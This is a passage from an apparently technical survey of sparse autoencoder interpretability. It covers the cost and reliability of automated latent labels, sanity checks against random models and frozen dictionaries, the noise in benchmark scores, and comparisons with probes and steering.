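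Some latents are difficult to label because the texts don't activate them often enough. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of web text. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. A latent that looks dead on a dashboard may therefore fire on other texts. Latents that depend on a long context are also hard to label, because the labeling model was given excerpts of just 32 tokens.

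### What labelling costs

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving comes from replacing simulation, which needs a prediction for every token.

Paulo and colleagues give separate prices for each scoring method. The following are for 100,000 latents, with 100 texts per latent:

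| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires the probabilities that the language model assigns to the tokens in its prompt. The providers of the best closed models did not offer access to these probabilities.

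Writing the descriptions cost $200 per million latents, or $20 per 100,000. Checking a description by detection cost about 30 times as much as writing it, so anyone with a large dictionary has a reason to publish labels without scores.

A more recent paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), reports that labelling 540 latents for Llama 3.2 1B with a similar procedure cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, labelling a million latents would cost about $93,000. The two estimates do not show that prices rose, because the cost depends heavily on the language model and on the number and length of the texts.

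### Similar labels for split latents

Automatic labels work worst where a dictionary has split a concept finely. A language model shown the top texts for each of the three base64 latents in A/1 could reasonably label all of them "base64 strings". That label would score well for all three against random texts, since ordinary text rarely contains base64. The researchers understood one of the three only after decoding the strings.

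Near-duplicate labels are easy to find on Neuronpedia. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists labels for a group of latents, all written by GPT-4o mini. Latent 3510 is "Mathematical expressions related to derivatives", and latent 3954 is "Mathematical concepts related to derivatives and calculus". The two latents may be products of feature splitting, or they may respond to quite different things that the labels describe too loosely. To find out, one would have to compare their directions and look for texts on which only one fires.

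EleutherAI suggested using feature splitting to make the scoring stricter. The language model would have to reject texts that activate latents with similar directions, instead of random texts. For the base64 digit latent, these could be strings that activate the base64 letter latent. But most base64 strings contain both letters and digits, so they activate both latents and are not counterexamples to either description. EleutherAI's first version did not fully account for latents that fire together, and its main results do not use this test.

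Labels also leave out the gaps that absorption creates. The language model that writes the label is given only texts on which the latent fires, so its input doesn't show that the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short". Random texts are unlikely to reveal the gap either, because most of them don't contain that word.

Neuronpedia can search 50 million latents and other directions by comparing the user's query with their labels. A search for San Francisco in Anthropic's widest dictionary could return eleven latents, each for something more specific than the city. If each covered an equal share of the mentions and no two fired together, the top result would fire on only about 9% of them. If a site holds dictionaries of several widths for the same model, the results can also mix a broad latent with the narrower ones that replace it in wider dictionaries.

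Neuronpedia's other search runs a text through a model and returns the latents that respond most strongly. It does not depend on labels, so it can find latents whose labels are wrong. But it also returns latents for everything in the text besides the concept the user is looking for. To narrow the results, the user can try several texts about the concept and keep the latents that appear every time. If the concept is split or absorbed, there may be no such latent, and the user has to collect a group of latents instead.

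### How reliable the labels are

A direct test of a label is to write new texts from it and check whether the latent fires. When EleutherAI had a language model write texts from 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced no texts that activated the latent. The model may have written poor texts, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context.

Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their sensitivity test by generating texts from a latent's examples rather than its label. When they also included the label in preliminary experiments, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

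They also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million, so latents in the widest dictionaries failed to fire on suitable new texts about twice as often. Differences in how often the latents fire did not explain the trend, which also appeared in Matryoshka dictionaries. Label scores, however, rise with width in both Paulo and colleagues' tests and SAEBench.

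The correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretability score was only 0.24. Some latents had high sensitivity but a low score, and when Tian and colleagues read the examples for these latents, most seemed easy to interpret. They attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test. A low dashboard score is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a latent without reading its examples.

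### Describing what a latent does to the output

Some latents are easier to explain from the tokens they boost than from the texts that activate them. EleutherAI describes a latent in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. The tokens it boosts most are "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. Llama could not explain the latent from its activating texts but identified its role when shown the boosted tokens. The correct description, "promotes female pronouns", would still score poorly on detection, because the scoring model would have to guess where such a pronoun was likely to come next.

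*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares three ways to label a latent. The first uses the texts that activate the latent most, and the second uses its logit weights. The third amplifies the latent on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. The second needs only one matrix multiplication, and the third needs only a few runs of the model.

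They tested each label in two ways:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five.
- For the output test, they steered the model with the latent and, separately, with two random latents. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

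Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from output effects usually did better on the output test. For latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the language model picked the right texts 49% of the time with labels from activating texts and 57% of the time with labels from logit weights. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave better results on both tests than using any one alone.

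In one of their examples, a latent fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and boosts words related to war. Neither fact describes the latent well by itself, but together they suggest that it is for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The input test is lenient, though, because a label can pass even if it fails on four of the five sentences. If one sentence activates the latent at strength 5 and the remaining four do not activate it, the average is 1, which is enough to pass if the latent does not activate on the other five sentences.

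Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions of how latents affect the model's output. For each latent, they steered the model and measured how much easier the description was to predict from the steered text than from the model's normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. Some latents that look uninterpretable on a dashboard may therefore have a simple effect on the output that the usual labels don't describe.

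### Labels from directions alone

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe a latent without any activating texts. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. At one layer, the researchers add the latent's direction to the activation vectors of part of the prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α*n***v**

Here **v** is the latent's direction scaled to length one, *n* is the average length of the activation vectors in that part of the prompt, and α sets the strength. They trained the later layers to turn the altered vectors into a description. After training, describing a new latent takes only one short prompt and no search through millions of tokens for examples.

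The training data were labels from Neuronpedia. Their reliability varies substantially, so the researchers first used a language model to filter out labels that were vague or that the examples did not support. In the best setting, Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, the new descriptions agreed with the existing labels for 56% of latents in a strictly filtered test set from the whole dictionary. Agreement was 80.5% for latents near the beginning of the dictionary, which Matryoshka training pushes to be general. At layer 53, with less training data, the two figures were 24.5% and 51.5%.

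Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a description can agree with a label and still be wrong, since the labels themselves come from activating texts. The method also uses only the latent's decoder, so it would describe the dog latent from the toy example as "dogs" whether or not the encoder makes it fire on labradors.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), the revised version of *Beyond Activation Patterns*, uses the encoder as well as the decoder, and needs neither texts nor a language model to write labels. It multiplies a latent's encoder row by the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, to score how strongly each token should activate the latent. Logit weights similarly score the tokens the latent should predict.

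The two calculations can give different answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder scores form coherent groups of tokens for many latents in the first layers, but for almost none after the first third of the model. The logit weights form coherent groups for almost no latents in the first layers, but for more than half in the last layer. An early latent with meaningless logit weights may therefore still have a clear role in recognising tokens.

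To count coherent groups, Liu and Deng check whether a latent's top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and whether its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They chose the cutoffs themselves, and these largely determine the total. For Gemma 2 2B, 24% of latents had coherent logit weights at the chosen cutoffs, but the share ranged from 50% at the loosest cutoffs they tried to 10% at the strictest. The pattern across layers changed much less with the cutoffs.

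They checked the results by ablating up to 100 latents per layer and measuring how much the score of each latent's top token changed. As a control, they ablated another latent that was active at the same place and had a decoder direction of similar length but no coherent group of tokens. Ablating the original latent changed the score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

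Other latents affect which tokens the model takes information from. Each head in an attention block computes a query for the current token and a key for every token it can read from, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Liu and Deng calculated how each head would distribute its attention if one latent's direction were the query and the directions of all the latents were the keys. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten keys. This was true of 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B but only 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablation again confirmed that the specialists had more effect on attention than comparable latents. A dashboard with activating texts and logit weights doesn't show these effects.

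Feature splitting may explain part of the difference between the two models. The Llama dictionary has 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary has 16,384. Liu and Deng suggest that a larger dictionary may divide one direction between several latents, each of which gives only a "diluted signal". In their derivation, a latent with direction **x** is split in a larger dictionary into two latents with directions α**x** and (1 − α)**x**. The first latent's attention scores are then α times those of the original.

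Suppose the original latent scores 6 with one key and 0 with 100 others. The head computes shares of attention by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total, so the first key gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 100), or 80%. If splitting halves the score to 3, the share falls to 17%. Neither new latent would then count as a specialist at a 50% cutoff, although the original would.

However, the derivation leaves out normalization, which the measurements include. Normalization rescales each direction to a standard length, so **x** and α**x** would receive the same score. Dilution must then come from split latents that point in different directions. In the dog example, a head that responds to the dog direction would give the labrador latent 0.71 times the score of a pure dog latent. A score of 6 would fall to 4.2, and the share of attention would fall from 80% to 41%.

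Liu and Deng offer splitting as one of several hypotheses. Each latent in the larger dictionary also competes with twice as many keys, far more than would be active on a real text, and the two language models have different architectures. Comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary for the same layer of one model would separate the effect of width from the effect of the model.

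## Tests against random dictionaries and random models

A latent's dashboard can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with what the language model learned. Activation vectors reflect the text as well as the model, and an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents may find patterns in almost any data. To separate these effects, researchers replace the model, or part of the dictionary, with random numbers and repeat the usual tests. If a score barely changes, that score is poor evidence about the part they replaced.

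### Shuffled weights in the one-layer model

As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in transformer A. This kept the architecture and the distribution of individual weights the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the structure that training had given the weights. They trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. This is unsurprising because even a model with random weights gives each token its own embedding vector and processes that vector consistently, so every token leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates a richer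 structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would.

This conclusion is based on their own reading of the latents. Of Claude's two tests described earlier, only the one on boosted tokens favoured the trained model.

### Random models with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the revised version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, repeated the comparison on larger models. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

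- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- a similar random model that kept the trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with the trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector as its embedding, so that tokens had no stable identity

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder and completed the fuzzing test, which measures whether a description picks out the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The share of variance explained was also broadly similar. Loss recovered was uninformative in this comparison because a random model predicts text badly whether or not a reconstruction replaces its activations.

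In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. The gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models, but the dictionaries were also wider, since they always had 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in wider dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to classify, so dictionary width may explain part of the trend.

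To see whether the latents themselves differed, they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ *p*ₜ ln *p*ₜ

A latent that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random models, it was lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models' latents therefore depended less on a single token, a difference that did not show up in the fuzzing scores. But high entropy alone doesn't make a latent meaningful, since the control had high entropy too.

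### Why latents from random models score well

One of the two sources of structure that Heap and colleagues consider in a random model is the text itself, which may already contain sparse features that random weights preserve. Suppose that a token's vector is **x** = Σ zⱼ**v**ⱼ, where only a few of the strengths zⱼ are above zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives W**x** = Σ zⱼ(W**v**ⱼ). The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so there are still sparse features for an autoencoder to find.

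Random networks may also create sparse structure themselves. When the researchers passed unstructured random noise through an untrained two-layer network, an autoencoder could describe the output almost as sparsely as it described the output for data built from sparse features. They leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer.

The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Heap and colleagues write that the 2023 scores distinguished effectively between trained and random one-layer models, but only the boosted-token test did so, unlike the activation test. In both studies, random models produced many latents tied to particular tokens, and descriptions of when latents fire could score well without any learned structure. Heap and colleagues did not score the latents' effects on the output, so the test that separated trained from random models in 2023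 has not been tried on the larger models.

Even if a random model gets a high average score, similar latents in a trained model may not all be artefacts. The trained model's later layers might well use a direction for "span", for example, and the average score can't show whether they do.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the dictionary random instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

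- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows are random and never change. The autoencoder still learns the directions and the thresholds for firing.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

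For BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, the averages over three random seeds were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, the researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other attributes, such as the language people speak there. The researchers also ran an automated interpretability test, in which a language model used a description of each latent to pick out the texts that activate it. In the paper's main comparison on this test, the baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90.

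Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones is too strong. Their headline figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different restricted baselines, and no single restricted dictionary matched the fully trained ones on both tests. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

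The frozen decoder's editing score is also less impressive than it looks, because an edit that did nothing could score 0.5. The score averages two parts, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged, and such an edit could get full marks on the second part and none on the first. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance but scored 0.485, against 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart. On Gemma, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, and its gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the fully trained dictionary's, so learned directions matter a great deal for this test.

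Probing is a less demanding test. For each property, it selects the latent that best separates texts with the property from texts without it. The researchers point out that with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with the property by chance.

### What the restricted dictionaries still learn

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be the sum of 0.8 times the old direction and 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature. Training could raise this to about 0.62 while staying within the 0.8 limit.

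Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature. But a partly aligned direction can still affect the model, as the latent for "short" did with a similarity of only 0.12 to the "S" probe.

Stricter limits support this reading. When each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, the new component could be at most about 0.31 of the vector's length, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely fixed directions, the score was about 0.56. A small learned component therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over fixed directions.

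The experiments weaken the case for judging a dictionary by its reconstruction error. After 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points by then, so they could not yet have settled on particular features.

The trained encoder explains why a dictionary with nearly random directions can have good labels. Automated interpretability tests only when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. David Chanin demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by taking a Gemma Scope dictionary and shuffling the directions among its latents. Every latent still fired on the same texts but wrote the direction of a different latent. He also tested an autoencoder with random weights throughout, adjusted to have nearly the same L0:

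| Dictionary | Automated interpretability | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| All weights random | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A dashboard would show the same activating texts for the trained and the shuffled dictionary, and only the panels about the output could differ.

The fully random autoencoder scored 0.69 on automated interpretability without learning anything, so the trained autoencoder's 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds. One reason for the high random score may be the illusion created by top examples, which Bolukbasi and colleagues also found for random directions. But the trained autoencoder still scored 0.10 higher, so a trained encoder makes latents easier to describe than a random one does.

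### Tests with known answers

Tests against random dictionaries and random models show what a score fails to measure. Researchers need data whose true features they already know to find out whether a dictionary recovers the right ones.

In board games, the rules determine many of the properties that a model should represent. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language. Many words and topics are rare, so sparse patterns in text tend to coincide with meaning even before a model processes the text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. An autoencoder may therefore find less meaningful structure in a random chess model than in a random language model.

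Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data in which they knew every feature. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

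In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count very rare and common features equally. Under the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 60% of all feature activity. The dictionaries may therefore have captured about half of the activity while missing most of the features. That could be enough for a rough description of typical inputs, but not for ruling out a rare feature. The pattern resembles the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept had to be common enough before a dictionary contained a latent for it.

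The failure with equally common features is harder to excuse. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit on the number of active features per token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK did not show this advantage on Gemma, where restricted TopK dictionaries again performed almost as well as the fully trained one.

Artificial tests can also give much better results. In one by Heap and colleagues, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost perfectly when it had enough latents and the penalty was in the right range. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests typically used dictionaries only about twice as wide as the activation vector, while theirs were 32 times as wide. Tests on artificial data are therefore most informative about data with a similar ratio of features to dimensions, and nobody knows that ratio for a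 language model.

### How noisy the scores are

Even a valid score is useful for comparing dictionaries only if it is precise enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin, who is also one of the authors of SAEBench, audited six of its measurements. He began by scoring the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Its automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.004. If two dictionaries each have one score, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

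2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 0.016

The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The 2.78 comes from the *t*-distribution because *s* is estimated from only five runs.

Those runs used 1,000 latents each. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 0.010. The two tests differ in their details, but with that much noise, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90, each from a single run, is close to the smallest the test can detect. It is therefore weak evidence either that full training improves the labels or that it makes no difference.

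Chanin also followed four quite different dictionaries through training and divided the spread between them by the fluctuations within each. The ratio was 1.8 for automated interpretability and 14.2 for squared error. With a ratio as low as 1.8, he says, choosing the best dictionary from one checkpoint is like flipping a coin. When he compared four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in a single setting, he could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

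On artificial data with known features, the two removal tests did worst:

- Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With its usual setting, which removes ten latents, the score still tended to be higher for better dictionaries. When the test removed 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64.
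- Targeted probe perturbation had practically no correlation with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones, at the usual setting of ten latents.

In the Gemma tests that removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries, which did especially well on these two tests. It also weakens SAEBench's finding that wider dictionaries are usually worse at removing spurious correlations. The audit did not examine the absorption measurement, so the evidence on absorption is unaffected.

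The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five. Its scores agreed fairly well with the known answers but levelled off too early. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability could not be tested this way, because artificial features have no texts for a language model to describe.

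### Probes, prompts and usefulness

Another test of a dictionary is whether it does a practical job better than simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recounts several discouraging results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. In the AxBench comparison, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering with latents worked less well than prompting the model, and less well than steering with a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation vector without a concept from the average with it. A team at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a probing task relevant to safety and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

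These results matter to anyone who needs a classifier or wants to steer a model. They don't settle whether latents are units of the model, because a dictionary could find the right units and still do worse on these tests. For example, a model might represent words beginning with "l" and words beginning with "L" as separate features. A perfect dictionary would have a latent for each, and neither latent alone could identify all the words that begin with that letter. A probe trained on labelled examples would add the two directions together.

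A latent can be useful without being a unit of the model. When the decoder was frozen at random directions, single latents still had an average probing accuracy of 0.69. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because it shows only that a property can be read from the activations. A claim near the top, about how the network computes its output, requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

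The classification and steering comparisons also favour methods that start with a property chosen in advance. A probe needs labelled examples of the property, and prompting needs someone to name it. A dictionary is trained without anyone choosing a property first. Its main attraction is that it might help people find properties they hadn't thought to look for, which these comparisons don't test.

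Korznikov and colleagues propose a different comparison for claims that a new design finds real features. Researchers would train the new dictionary and the three restricted ones on the same data, with several seeds, and report the difference on each test separately.
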